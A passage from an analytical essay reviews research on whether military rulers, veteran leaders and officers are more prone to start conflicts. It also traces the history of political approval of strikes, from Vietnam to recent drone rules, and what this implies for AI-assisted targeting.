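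Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) offered a third explanation, based on what happens to rulers after they lose power. Military dictators are more likely than civilian ones to end up dead or in prison, so they are less willing to make concessions that might lead to their removal. The threat of punishment may restrain officers who serve civilians, but it can make compromise look more dangerous than war to a general who already rules. However, Debs and Goemans studied involvement in wars and did not claim that military dictators start more of them.

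General Leopoldo Galtieri became head of Argentina's junta in December 1981 and invaded the Falkland Islands less than four months later. In *Trigger-happy?*, Siverson and Johnson (2016) asked whether such haste is typical by measuring how long leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999 waited before starting their first dispute. Military rulers were the only autocrats who started disputes significantly early, and the effect was largest for strongmen. Siverson and Johnson reason that new leaders have little need yet to distract the public, so early attacks fit Weeks's account of officers' beliefs better than Lai and Slater's account of insecurity.

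These results depend on which regimes count as military. Weeks uses the same four labels as Lai and Slater but applies them differently. For the years both datasets cover, Siverson and Johnson found 105 juntas in Weeks's data and 50 in Lai and Slater's, with only 16 in common. The juntas in Weeks's data started disputes significantly early, but those in Lai and Slater's did not.

### Officers in the cabinet

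Regime labels also hide changes within a regime. *Generals in the Cabinet* (White, 2021) therefore studies the presence of officers in national governments, which varies substantially among regimes of the same type. White's earlier post for Political Violence at a Glance, *Conflict, Generations, and Long-term Change in Civil-Military Relations* (2017), treats it as established that governments in which the military has a large role are more likely to initiate conflict. It adds that they are more likely to repress opponents and make poor strategic decisions.

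White also shows that conflict can change who governs. Officers dominated Egypt's cabinet until Israel defeated Egypt in 1967. By the war of 1973, civilians held most posts and officers were largely confined to defence, a change that many senior officers supported. White (2016) argues in *Crises and Crisis Generations* that major international crises make armed forces more professional and less political, in both the short and the long term. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 under the more civilian cabinet, but that cabinet had inherited the conflict, so the attack is little evidence of whether civilians are more warlike. The change in the cabinet would not appear in Kim's data, which classify Egypt as partly military from 1953 to 2008.

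### The effect of dangerous borders

The conditions that bring officers to power may also cause conflicts. Suppose that threatened countries, those with a neighbour that claims part of their territory, start a dispute in 20 per cent of years and other countries do so in 5 per cent, whoever governs them. Suppose also that 80 per cent of years of military rule occur in threatened countries, but only 20 per cent of years of civilian dictatorship do.

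In 100 years of each type of government, the military governments will start 17 disputes on average, 16 in threatened countries and one in secure ones. The civilian dictatorships will start eight, four in each kind of country. Officers and civilians in this example are equally likely to start a dispute when they face the same level of threat, but a researcher who ignored threat would conclude that officers are more than twice as belligerent.

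Kim argues that the real pattern has a similar cause. A government facing a territorial threat builds a large army and gives officers more money and autonomy. It could reduce the risk of a coup by promoting loyal officers over able ones or by setting military units against one another, but either would weaken its defences. The army therefore becomes strong enough to take power. Kim found that juntas were two to three times as likely, depending on how he measured rivalry, to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals. He found no such pattern for other types of dictatorship.

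He then tested whether military regimes still looked aggressive once he allowed for these threats. His data cover 1946 to 2000 and contain 849,862 observations, each recording whether one state started a dispute with another in a given year. The table converts his estimates into odds, with the odds for a democracy set at 1.

| What the model allows for | Machine | Boss | Junta | Strongman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
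| Power, alliances, trade and geography | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus territorial rivalries | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus all rivalries | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Territorial rivalries, plus a separate baseline for each pair of states | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

In the first row, juntas are more likely to start disputes than party machines. If there were no difference between them, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time. When Kim accounts for territorial rivalries, that figure rises to 19 per cent, too high for most researchers to rule out chance. With all rivalries included, or with a separate baseline for each pair of states, machines appear slightly more likely than juntas to start disputes. Bosses, who are civilians, have the highest odds of starting disputes in every row.

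The second row does not fully support Kim's claim that the association between military rule and conflict disappears. Juntas' odds of conflict were 46 per cent higher than machines' before he accounted for territorial rivalries and 26 per cent higher afterwards. The remaining gap could be real or due to chance. Strongmen also remain more conflict-prone than machines in that row, but the difference is at the edge of conventional statistical significance.

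Kim's better evidence comes from models with a separate baseline for each pair of states. The baselines account for hostility that no variable captures, such as hostility over an old massacre or a shared river. Even without the rivalry variables, these models show no greater aggression by military regimes. Kim got similar results from models that rely only on changes within each pair, such as a change in Argentina from civilian to military dictatorship. When he counted as initiators only states trying to change the status quo by force, machines started significantly more disputes than juntas.

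He also separated territorial disputes from other disputes. Juntas started more territorial disputes than machines did, but not more disputes of other kinds. This pattern favours Kim's explanation over one based on military training, because an officer who saw force as a routine tool should also use it in quarrels over fishing or trade. It also counts against the idea that a general tolerance of violence produces both military rule and conflict.

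Kim's argument is weakest in adjusting for rivalry, because a military government may create that rivalry. In the two-group example, suppose the threatened countries had been secure until officers took power and began pressing old claims on their neighbours. The governments would still start 17 and eight disputes, but military rule would have caused the difference. Comparing countries only within the threatened group and within the secure group would hide that effect.

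One of Kim's measures of rivalry makes this problem worse because it requires at least three militarized disputes between the same two states. Adjusting for past disputes may remove part of what a study of disputes aims to explain. Kim acknowledges that he treats territorial rivalries as if the regimes had not chosen them, and he calls for research on whether military rulers start more of them. Argentina's claim to the Falklands was much older than Galtieri's junta, which fits Kim's account, but the junta still chose to invade.

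Mukhametov also doubts that military rulers are unusually aggressive. Under one classification, he found that civilian dictatorships initiated 36 per cent of the 38 wars in his data and military dictatorships 26 per cent. The difference is only about four wars, and the percentages don't account for how long each type of regime governed. If civilian dictatorships had governed for twice as many years in total as military ones, they would have started fewer wars per year of rule.

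The studies give little reason to think that military rule makes a country start more disputes than a comparable party dictatorship would, but they don't rule out an effect, especially for strongmen. There is stronger evidence that a civilian who rules without restraint is more dangerous than a committee of officers.

### Leaders who served and leaders who fought

Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, studied the personal histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who governed between 1875 and 2004. They separated leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat from those who had fought, and recorded which leaders had been rebels. They expected military service to make force seem familiar and useful, and combat to teach leaders the harm that force does.

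Before any adjustments, leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat started a dispute in about 24 per cent of observations, each covering roughly a year in office. The figure was about 22 per cent for leaders with combat experience and 14 per cent for those who had never served.

Horowitz and Stam then controlled for the country's power, its type of government, the leader's age and whether other states had recently challenged the country. With these controls, the estimated chance of starting a dispute in a year was 12 per cent for leaders without military service, 13 per cent for combat veterans and 18 per cent for those who had served without seeing combat. Before rounding, the chance was 55 per cent higher for leaders who had served without combat than for those who had never served. Service without combat also nearly doubled the odds of starting a war. A background as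 a rebel raised the chance of a dispute by 58 per cent.

Leaders' combat experience raised the risk that they would start a dispute where civilian control was weak. In data from 1945 to 1999, the effect of combat experience on the chance of starting a dispute was about 12 percentage points higher in military regimes than elsewhere. Horowitz and Stam attribute this partly to how leaders reach office. American voters chose Dwight Eisenhower as president rather than a more aggressive general such as Douglas MacArthur or Curtis LeMay. Military regimes are more likely to have leaders who took power by force, such as South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan.

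The same tables also give reason to doubt how far the main finding applies to democracies. In a model that separates extreme autocracies from all other countries, the effect of service without combat in the other countries is only about one percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In another model, limited to the years after 1945, the effect is 7.5 points outside military regimes, but that group includes civilian dictatorships as well as democracies. Horowitz and Stam conclude that leaders like George W. Bush, who served without fighting, are riskier than combat veterans like John F. Kennedy, but their evidence for this is weaker for democracies than for autocracies.

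Selection is a problem here too, since a country that expects trouble may prefer a leader with a military background. Horowitz and Stam looked at leaders who took over through a regular process after their predecessor died of natural causes. Voters' expectations of war do not explain why a vice president takes office this way. Among these leaders, military service without combat was still associated with more disputes.

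Horowitz and Stam also examined countries that had been free of disputes for five years, where voters and elites had less reason to look for a wartime leader. In these countries, a leader's military service roughly doubled the odds of a dispute, whether or not the leader had seen combat. Horowitz and Stam suggest that any military background makes a dispute more likely in such countries. That may be right, but it means that combat experience does not reliably make leaders more cautious, even in their own results.

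### From starting conflicts to choosing targets

All these studies measure the start of disputes or wars, and none of their datasets records how armed forces chose targets. Suppose one country starts a single war in ten years and strikes 10,000 targets nominated by software, while another starts three border clashes in which soldiers choose the targets themselves. The data would show one initiation for the first country and three for the second, even though the first delegated more targeting to software. Most of the data also end around 2000, and Mukhametov's list of wars ends in 2007, before armed forces had today's AI targeting systems.

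Evidence about juntas is also a poor guide to how professional officers under civilian control behave. A junta can set its own limit on civilian casualties, whereas a NATO commander is given one by politicians and can be removed from command for ignoring it. Galtieri's haste in 1982 is therefore weak evidence of how an American general would treat a recommendation from Maven.

Weeks and Kim disagree about juntas, but both link conflict to rulers whose colleagues cannot restrain them, and this finding may be more useful. A ruler who will not face consequences for a failed invasion is unlikely to face them for a mistaken air strike, so he has less reason to check how software picks targets. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone in a regime notices a failed invasion, but even a vigilant cabinet may miss one wrong building among thousands of targets.

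Horowitz and Stam's findings about personal experience are harder to apply. Horowitz and Stam count leaders as having seen combat if they deployed to a zone where enemy action might have killed them. By that rule, an officer who has only approved strikes from a distant command post has served without combat, the background they associate with more disputes. But they studied people who went on to lead countries, generally long after their military service, and measured whether those leaders started disputes. Their findings therefore don't show that such officers approve strikes too readily or trust software too much.

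## American studies of officers, veterans and civilian officials

American officers have always answered to civilian politicians, so studying them avoids generalising from juntas to officers everywhere. Researchers have asked American officers and civilians the same questions about war, and have compared the number of veterans in government with the record of disputes over nearly two centuries. They mostly find that people with military experience are slower to start conflicts but favour heavier force once fighting begins. It is therefore unclear whether officers would be slower or quicker than civilians to hand targeting to software.

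### The Triangle Institute survey

During the 1990s, American politicians and scholars worried that the armed forces were growing apart from the society they served. To find out whether this was happening, the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a consortium of scholars at three North Carolina universities, surveyed about 4,900 people in 1998 and 1999. In "The Gap," published in *The National Interest*, the project's directors, Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn, compared officers marked for advancement with influential civilians and the general public.

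According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap*, the officers surveyed had won places at staff and war colleges, which prepare officers for higher command, or had just become generals or admirals. The researchers left out enlisted personnel and ordinary officers, so the survey covers people who might one day approve strikes but few of those who build target files or fly drones.

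In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Feaver and the political scientist Christopher Gelpi draw on the same survey and argue that influential civilians who have never served are more likely to advocate force than either officers or civilian leaders with military experience. In *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (2013), they report that civilians who had never served were five times as likely as officers to call using the armed forces to "meet humanitarian needs abroad" very important. Officers tended to call it somewhat important. The historian Andrew Bacevich, who reviewed *Choosing Your Battles* for the Independent Institute, notes that the gap is especially wide when no vital American interest is at stake.

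The groups differed more over how to fight. Feaver and Gelpi asked whether the United States should use force incrementally, with constraints to reduce the risk of escalation, or decisively, to achieve total victory. Civilians who had never served were far more likely to choose constraints, while officers and influential veterans favoured decisive force and more escalation. Feaver and Gelpi connect the two sets of answers to the Powell Doctrine, named after General Colin Powell, which holds that a country should use force rarely but decisively.

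Veterans' opinions generally fell between those of officers and civilians who had never served, but were closer to the officers'. Feaver and Gelpi conclude that the important division is between people who have ever served in the military and people who have not. A former officer who runs a defence ministry may therefore think about force much as serving officers do, even though the ministry is under civilian control.

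The question about decisive force combines several choices, including how many troops to send and which targets to allow. An officer who wants 500,000 troops instead of 50,000 may still accept every restriction on bombing towns. Another may want fewer troops but permission to strike power stations. Both could choose "decisively", but only the second wants looser limits on targets. The answers show that officers dislike using force gradually, but they are weaker evidence that officers would accept more civilian deaths.

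### Two centuries of disputes

Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, examined American militarized interstate disputes from 1816 to 1992 to see whether the opinions found in surveys affect what a government does. They estimated how the percentage of veterans in the executive branch and the legislature was related to the probability that the United States would start a dispute, and to the level of force it would use once a dispute had begun.

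As the percentage of veterans rose, the United States became less likely to start disputes but used more force in the ones it started. Feaver and Gelpi call both effects substantial, even after allowing for the usual predictors of conflict. Feaver and Kohn add that the effect on starting disputes is statistically stronger than that of many other factors known to influence the use of force.

These estimates rest on less evidence than a span of 177 years might suggest. *Choosing Your Battles* covers 111 instances in that period, or about two every three years. The proportion of veterans also changes slowly, rising after a large war and falling as that generation retires, so there are only a few rises and falls to compare. Feaver and Kohn report that for the first 75 years of the twentieth century, veterans were more common in Congress than among other Americans of the same age. By the mid-1990s,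 they were less common in Congress than in the population at large. Other conditions also change over decades. A Congress full of veterans, for example, usually represents voters who also remember a war, and those voters may be the ones restraining the government.

The finding about escalation may also arise because governments with many veterans stay out of minor disputes. Suppose any government would use force at level 1 in a minor dispute and level 4 in a serious one. A government with few veterans enters six minor disputes and four serious ones, so its average level is 2.2. A government with many veterans enters only one of the minor disputes but the same four serious ones, so its average is 3.4. The second government appears more forceful, although both would use the same force in any dispute they entered. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because officers and veterans said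 in the survey that they preferred decisive force.

If the pattern is real, a government with more veterans could fight less often and still strike more targets. For instance, ten small conflicts with 100 strikes each produce 1,000 strikes, while six larger ones with 300 each produce 1,800. The government that fought less often would then have more targeting to do and more reason to look for software to help.

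### Advice in Cold War crises

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied the advice that officers gave to presidents in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). He found that military leaders were on the whole no more eager than civilian advisers to intervene, but once a president had decided to fight, they usually wanted to use more force, and sooner. Their advice had the most influence when they argued against using force. These findings support Feaver and Gelpi's claim that officers want more force once an intervention is decided. They give weaker support to the claim that officers are more reluctant than civilians to intervene, since Betts found only that they were no more eager.

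Vietnam is a difficult case for any simple rule about veterans. President Johnson had served in the navy during the Second World War, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had analysed bombing operations for the Army Air Forces. Although both were veterans, they increased the pressure on North Vietnam gradually while the chiefs of the armed services asked for heavier bombing. The Triangle Institute's researchers later associated this gradual approach with civilians who had never served.

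One reason may be that "veteran" covers too many kinds of experience. Someone who calculated bomb loads in an office and someone who led a platoon under fire are both veterans, but they learned different things about war. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders around the world who had served without seeing combat started more disputes than those who had never served, although the difference was much smaller outside extreme autocracies. A single percentage of veterans, like the one Gelpi and Feaver used, combines these backgrounds.

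Advisers also differ within each group. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 Cold War decision-makers were. Leaders were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the leaders' own dispositions. Knowing what each adviser believes would therefore be more useful than counting the military officers among them. For example, a president who consults three hawkish civilians and one cautious general may be more likely to fight than one who consults four cautious generals or four cautious civilians.

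Military service has also become rarer since the Cold War. In a comment printed by the publisher of *Choosing Your Battles*, Betts notes that the demands of war put a large share of Americans through the armed forces for half a century. He thinks the end of that shared experience makes the difference in attitudes politically critical. Nearly 9 per cent of the population was on active duty at the height of the Second World War, compared with about half of 1 per cent in the decade after 2001, according to a Pew Research Center report covered by KENW, an American public broadcaster. Many of the veterans in Gelpi and Feaver's data had no choice about serving, whereas veterans who enter politics now volunteered and may have held different views about force before they joined.

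### How wide the gap is, and where it comes from

Researchers who study other questions or groups find a narrower gap. In *A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society?*, Holsti (1998) used surveys from 1976 to 1996 and found that military and civilian leaders had moved further apart in ideology, mainly because more officers identified as conservative Republicans. On some issues, though, their views had begun to converge. Political identity is therefore a poor guide to an officer's view of a particular use of force.

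Szayna (2007), in *The civil-military gap in the United States*, analysed the Triangle Institute survey for the US Army at RAND, a research organisation. Officers and civilians differed on a variety of subjects, but according to RAND's summary of the study, the differences mostly disappeared on attitudes that bear on civilian control and military effectiveness. This does not refute Feaver and Gelpi, who were interested in when and how to fight, but it suggests caution about treating officers and civilians as two camps that disagree about everything.

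The results also depend on which civilians officers are compared with. Zwald and Berejikian, in *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, compared the views of 470 serving officers and a representative sample of the public on the proper role of military force and the causes and costs of future wars. They confirmed only some aspects of Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative military mind. Officers could be more hawkish than the average voter but less eager to intervene than the officials who advise a president. Because voters don't write rules of engagement, officials are usually the more useful comparison for decisions about targeting.

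People who favour decisive force may be more likely to join the armed forces and win promotion, or officers may acquire the preference through training and service. *The Character and Origins of Military Attitudes on the Use of Force* (Jost, Meshkin and Schub, 2022) examines this question. In the Triangle Institute survey, differences of opinion remained after the researchers allowed for sex, race, religion and other background characteristics, and the gap with influential civilians was wider among senior officers than junior ones. Feaver and Kohn suspect that the armed forces attract and promote a certain kind of person, but the same pattern would appear if officers changed their minds as they rose.

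If officers learn their attitudes in the military, a staff college that taught them how targeting programs fail might make them more careful. But new courses would probably achieve less than new promotion rules if the armed forces mostly recruit and promote people who already hold those attitudes.

*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* suggests a third possibility, that officers are cautious about war because civilians can punish them for failure. That caution might not extend to targeting errors that ministers are unlikely to notice.

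### Who should set the limits

In the part of the Triangle Institute survey closest to targeting, researchers asked officers what role the military should play in several decisions about the use of force. Most thought it should "insist" on its view of the rules of engagement, the exit strategy and the kinds of units to use, rather than merely advise or argue in private. Feaver and Kohn trace this assertiveness to Vietnam, which officers still blamed partly on civilian micromanagement.

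Many officers rejected this interpretation when the researchers presented it to them. Yet many of those who objected also argued that officers should insist that politicians follow their advice, and resign in protest if civilian leaders seemed to be pursuing a reckless policy. One very senior officer thought that middle-ranking colleagues did not understand that nobody "insists" on anything when giving advice in the Oval Office. Among the officers, 93 per cent called civilian control "absolutely safe and secure", compared with 59 per cent of influential civilians.

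In *Twice the Citizen*, Brooks and Grewal (2022) argue that people in the armed forces who feel superior to civilian society are more inclined to limit civilian authority. Such people may bypass politicians and appeal to the public, insist that politicians follow military advice, or seek what Brooks and Grewal call "reserve domains", areas of policy that the military oversees wholly or in part. The study uses the Triangle Institute's existing data on 2,901 officers and cadets, along with surveys of 275 veterans in 2014 and 770 West Point cadets in 2020.

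Targeting software could easily become a reserve domain. Officers might accept a cabinet's civilian casualty threshold but treat the program that estimates the deaths as an internal technical matter. If they then adopted a model that produced lower estimates, fewer strikes would exceed the threshold and go to the cabinet. An officer who thinks the military should insist on the rules of engagement will probably expect to control the software's settings as well.

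Politicians may also find it harder to object than they did in 1998. An essay in War on the Rocks compares the Triangle Institute's results with those of a later survey and finds that Americans have become considerably more deferential to the military. A minister who overrules the generals on a program's settings would then have less public support, particularly if few voters understand the settings.

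### From caution about war to caution about AI

Officers who are cautious about war may not be cautious about AI targeting. One reason to expect that they would be is that officers hesitate to start wars because they know that plans go wrong and combat is confusing. Targeting software can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, especially against an enemy whose vehicles and habits do not resemble the examples in its training data, so officers might be slow to rely on it for the same reason.

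The same survey can support the opposite inference. Officers who have gone to war want to win quickly and with few constraints, and software could help them do so. Suppose an enemy army has 400 headquarters, many in ordinary buildings such as office blocks. A government that prefers gradual pressure might destroy one a week and wait for the enemy to negotiate. A handful of analysts could prepare the target files for that without AI. A commander who wants to destroy all 400 in two nights, before the enemy can move them, needs all the files at once. If each file takes a team of analysts two days, 20 teams would need 40 days. A program that prepared all the files in an afternoon would make the commander's plan possible.

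The survey suggests that officers' caution varies with the decision and is not the general trait that the first inference assumes. An officer can doubt that a war is worth fighting and still want to use every available means once it starts. Officers' reluctance depended on the purpose of the war, and was strongest for humanitarian missions and others unrelated to vital interests. On escalation, the same officers were less cautious than civilians who had never served.

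The second inference assumes that officers would see AI as a source of extra force rather than a new constraint, but that depends on the program. One that proposes 400 targets adds force, but an officer who dislikes political limits may, for the same reason, dislike a program that excludes any target with more than 20 expected civilian deaths. The inference also assumes that officers care more about speed than about who does the work. A general who has time to assemble more aircraft and human analysts can fight decisively without AI.

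Officers' concern for their own troops complicates both inferences. Feaver and Kohn found that officers were much less willing than the public to accept American casualties in peacekeeping and similar interventions. They doubt that officers were simply protecting themselves, and suggest that officers lacked confidence in political leaders or expected any deaths to make the operation look like a failure. Either reason would make an uncrewed weapon attractive. It would be a weaker reason to favor a program that ranks targets at headquarters, because the pilots or soldiers who attack those targets would face the same danger as before.

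Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* illustrates the choice between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians with an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An air strike spares the attacking soldiers but may hit the house. Sending troops into the outpost protects the family but endangers the troops. Doing nothing protects both but leaves the outpost in place. The example accompanies a survey by a researcher named Bell, who asked American cadets about restraint, and the article concludes, with reservations, that the US Army teaches its cadets restraint fairly well. A small drone that could enter the outpost and reliably tell fighters from the family would appeal to officers whether they cared most about the troops or the family. If it couldn't tell them apart, only an officer who cared most about the troops would have a reason to send it.

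Civilians who prefer limited force are not necessarily cautious about machines. A president who wants a small operation without American military deaths has a strong reason to send autonomous drones. Many politicians in the 1990s believed that the American public would not tolerate casualties. Feaver and Gelpi call this a myth and argue that the public turns against wars it expects to lose. Bacevich is unconvinced and points out that support for the intervention in Somalia fell from 43 to 36 per cent after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, a drop that Feaver and Gelpi do not consider drastic. Whoever is right, a president who believes that voters will not tolerate casualties will value weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. Such a president might reject a general's plan for a massive air campaign, order a few small strikes instead, and give machines more control over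 each strike than the general would have allowed.

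## The historical record of who may approve a strike

President Lyndon Johnson approved the bombing of individual bridges in North Vietnam. A generation later, President George H. W. Bush left most targets in Iraq to his generals. Both were civilians commanding the same armed forces, so something other than civilian control must explain the difference. These presidents were delegating to commanders, not machines, but the procedures for approving strikes at least show what leaders did rather than what people tell surveys they would prefer.

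### Johnson's targets in North Vietnam

The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed bombing 94 fixed targets in North Vietnam, most of them in the network that supplied the war in the South. The Defense Department's general counsel found the list lawful, but President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, rejected it. Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, describes how the White House instead approved targets weekly, and later monthly. Commanders needed White House permission to attack any bridge, or anything within 30 miles of Hanoi or 10 miles of the port of Haiphong.

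No president before Lyndon Johnson had involved himself so closely in choosing targets, according to Thompson's *To Hanoi and Back* (2000), an official Air Force history. American leaders feared that heavier bombing would bring China into the war. Parks, a fierce critic of the civilians, also blames Johnson's discomfort with the military for his close involvement. In February 1964, Johnson began discussing the war with a few advisers over Tuesday lunches, but no member of the Joint Chiefs became a regular guest until late 1967 (Poole and Andrade, *Chairmen in Crisis*, 2013).

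Officers and civilians did not each hold a single view. In April 1964 the heads of the Air Force and the Marines wanted to expand operations immediately. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the heads of the Army and Navy opposed this. Later a civilian, Air Force Secretary Harold Brown, argued to McNamara for more attacks in the north of the country.

The White House also controlled less of the bombing than is often assumed. Parks reports that of 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, only 1,000 were against the 22 fixed targets the White House had authorised. On nearly all the others, pilots searched roads and railways for trucks and similar targets. Politicians decided where those pilots could fly but did not choose the individual targets.

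Slow approval worked badly against targets that could move. Pilots could attack certain anti-aircraft missile sites only after photographs showed missiles there, and by then the North Vietnamese had often moved them. Subordinate commanders also made the rules stricter. When the White House told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, subordinates turned this into a complete ban because they worried about the repercussions of any incident.

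In 1972 President Nixon loosened the limits and let B-52s strike near Hanoi and Haiphong. General John Lavelle lost his command that year after an airman alleged that false reports had hidden small, unauthorised raids. White House tapes released decades later suggest that Nixon had wanted wider strikes and let Lavelle take the blame, so the raids may not have been what Feaver calls shirking.

### A general cuts back the bombing of Baghdad

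Soon after the bombing began in the 1991 Gulf War, Bush promised an audience of Reserve officers that American forces would never again fight "with one hand tied behind their back". Commanders had broad latitude to plan targets, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that many saw this as a reaction to Vietnam. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), Bush still personally approved attacks on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons sites, after General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had endorsed them. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the war, also acknowledged some political constraints at the time.

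On 13 February 1991, American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which the coalition believed was a command post. More than 400 people died. According to *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (West, 2020), military leaders made the decision and did not know that civilians sheltered on the top floor at night. Iraq let foreign television crews film the bodies without censorship.

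Powell then told his staff to review the targets. Arkin (1997), in *Baghdad*, says it was largely Powell and decision-makers in Washington who curtailed strikes on the capital, because they thought the harm to civilians outweighed the military benefit. Stealth aircraft made 37 strikes on Baghdad on 13 February and ten the next day, but none for the four days after that. (Bad weather also disrupted strikes during the war, so policy may not explain the whole gap.)

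Powell overestimated how heavily Baghdad had been bombed. He asked what use there was in "making the rubble bounce", but Arkin counts only 330 weapons delivered on the city in 43 days. Being a general had neither given Powell an accurate picture of the campaign nor made him insensitive to civilian deaths, or at least to the reaction they caused.

### Allied capitals and the war over Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its violence against the Albanians of Kosovo. The allies had expected to need about two days and had approved only about 50 targets in advance. According to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, allied governments wanted to review individual fixed targets as the war went on. They feared that civilian deaths would turn the public against the war and split the alliance. The commanding general approved 778 fixed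 targets, but 495 of them also needed approval from above him, which often took another two weeks. More than 150 targets were still waiting when the bombing stopped.

Approvals also came piecemeal. Planners who wanted to halt production at an oil refinery submitted several targets there but received permission for only some, so the attack didn't shut the refinery down.

Two of the people in charge remembered the arrangement differently. Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, says that politicians in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin decided on fixed targets, and that he could choose only mobile ones, such as tanks. Human Rights Watch quotes the American defense secretary, William Cohen, as saying that military commanders soon received authority over "entire classes of targets", while capitals reviewed only the sensitive ones, such as those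 in downtown Belgrade. The GAO's figures fall between the two accounts. The other 283 fixed targets, 36 per cent of the total, did not need approval from anyone above the commanding general, which is a larger share than Short implies. But the general could approve fixed targets himself only later in the operation, and only where he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

Some senior officers told the GAO that political caution had made the war two or three times longer. Nobody can check this, and the GAO's interviews were overwhelmingly with American officers, who had good reason to dislike the reviews. Some senior officials also doubted that the campaign would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. Political control of targets may have been necessary to get 19 governments to agree to a war.

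### Thirty civilians in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Human Rights Watch gives this figure, as does a press report circulated in July 2003 by CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq. Senator John Kerry put the threshold at 50 in a question printed by Common Dreams (2009). Thirty is better supported, and Kerry may have confused the number of strikes with the number of deaths, since commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold, according to the press report.

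Rumsfeld approved every one of them. Allied aircraft carried out about 20,000 strikes in the war, so he reviewed roughly one in 400. The threshold may still have had an effect, because officers may have dropped strikes that they expected him to reject, or changed the weapon or the hour of attack until the estimate fell below 30. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold made officers more careful or only led them to report estimates just below it.

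A threshold for each strike also doesn't limit total civilian deaths. A single strike with an estimate of 31 deaths would go to the secretary, but a hundred strikes with an estimate of 29 each could go ahead without a politician approving any of them, and they would kill 2,900 civilians if the estimates were right.

Thresholds from different wars are hard to compare because they can separate different levels of command. In the war against Islamic State, the American commander could order strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians without asking US Central Command, according to a USA Today report summarised by Common Dreams (2016). Above ten, the commander had to ask another officer, so this limit was not necessarily stricter than the threshold of 30 for asking the defense secretary.

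### Presidential rules outside war zones

Since 2013, American presidents have written separate rules for killing suspected terrorists in places where the United States is not fighting a conventional war, which at various times have included Yemen and Somalia. President Obama's guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials from several agencies reviewed each name, and the president made the decision when they disagreed or when the target was an American.

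President Trump replaced this with looser rules in October 2017. He approved a general plan for each country, and commanders could choose targets within it without sending each name to Washington. The default rule still required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. But the New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries kept that standard only for women and children and accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

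President Biden suspended those rules on his first day in office and issued his own in October 2022. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump had again relaxed the limits and let commanders approve strikes on a wider range of people.

| Rules | Who approved | Standard for civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The president approved plans for each country; agency heads approved named targets if the reviewing officials agreed, and otherwise the president did | Near certainty of no civilian deaths or injuries |
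| Trump, 2017 | The president approved plans for each country; commanders and agencies chose targets within them | Near certainty by default, with a lower standard for adult men in some countries |
| Biden, 2022 | The president approved each person added to the target list | Near certainty of no civilian deaths or injuries |
| Trump, 2025 | Commanders, with fewer referrals to Washington | The administration published no new standard at the time |

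All these rules allowed strikes in self-defence, including in defence of local partner forces, and commanders in Somalia relied on this exception even when the White House was strict about other strikes.

The changes of 2017, 2022 and 2025 followed the president's preferences far more closely than the defense secretary's background. James Mattis, the defense secretary during the loosening of 2017, was a retired Marine general who favoured giving commanders more freedom. In October 2017 he told Congress that American aircraft in Afghanistan no longer had to wait until enemy fighters were close to friendly forces before attacking. But Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, was a retired Army general who had needed the same waiver from Congress as Mattis, and he served under the stricter rules of 2022. Pete Hegseth, who oversaw the loosening of 2025, was a former National Guard officer who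 came to the job from television.

Delegation can also shift blame. In September 2025, American forces attacked a boat that the administration said was carrying drugs, then struck again, killing survivors. After the second strike became a scandal, the White House said that Hegseth had authorised the operation, but that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike and acted within his authority.

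### Nuclear weapons and authority given in advance

A government that lets a machine attack has to decide beforehand when the machine may do so. The closest precedent is nuclear predelegation, in which a president authorises officers to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances because there may be no time to seek approval or nobody left to give it.

In the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower began authorizing officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. He first allowed this to defend American territory against air attack, then accepted broader instructions that covered other kinds of attack. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a 1957 draft that limited officers to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately. The National Security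 Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed that Eisenhower approved the instructions to his top commanders in late 1959.

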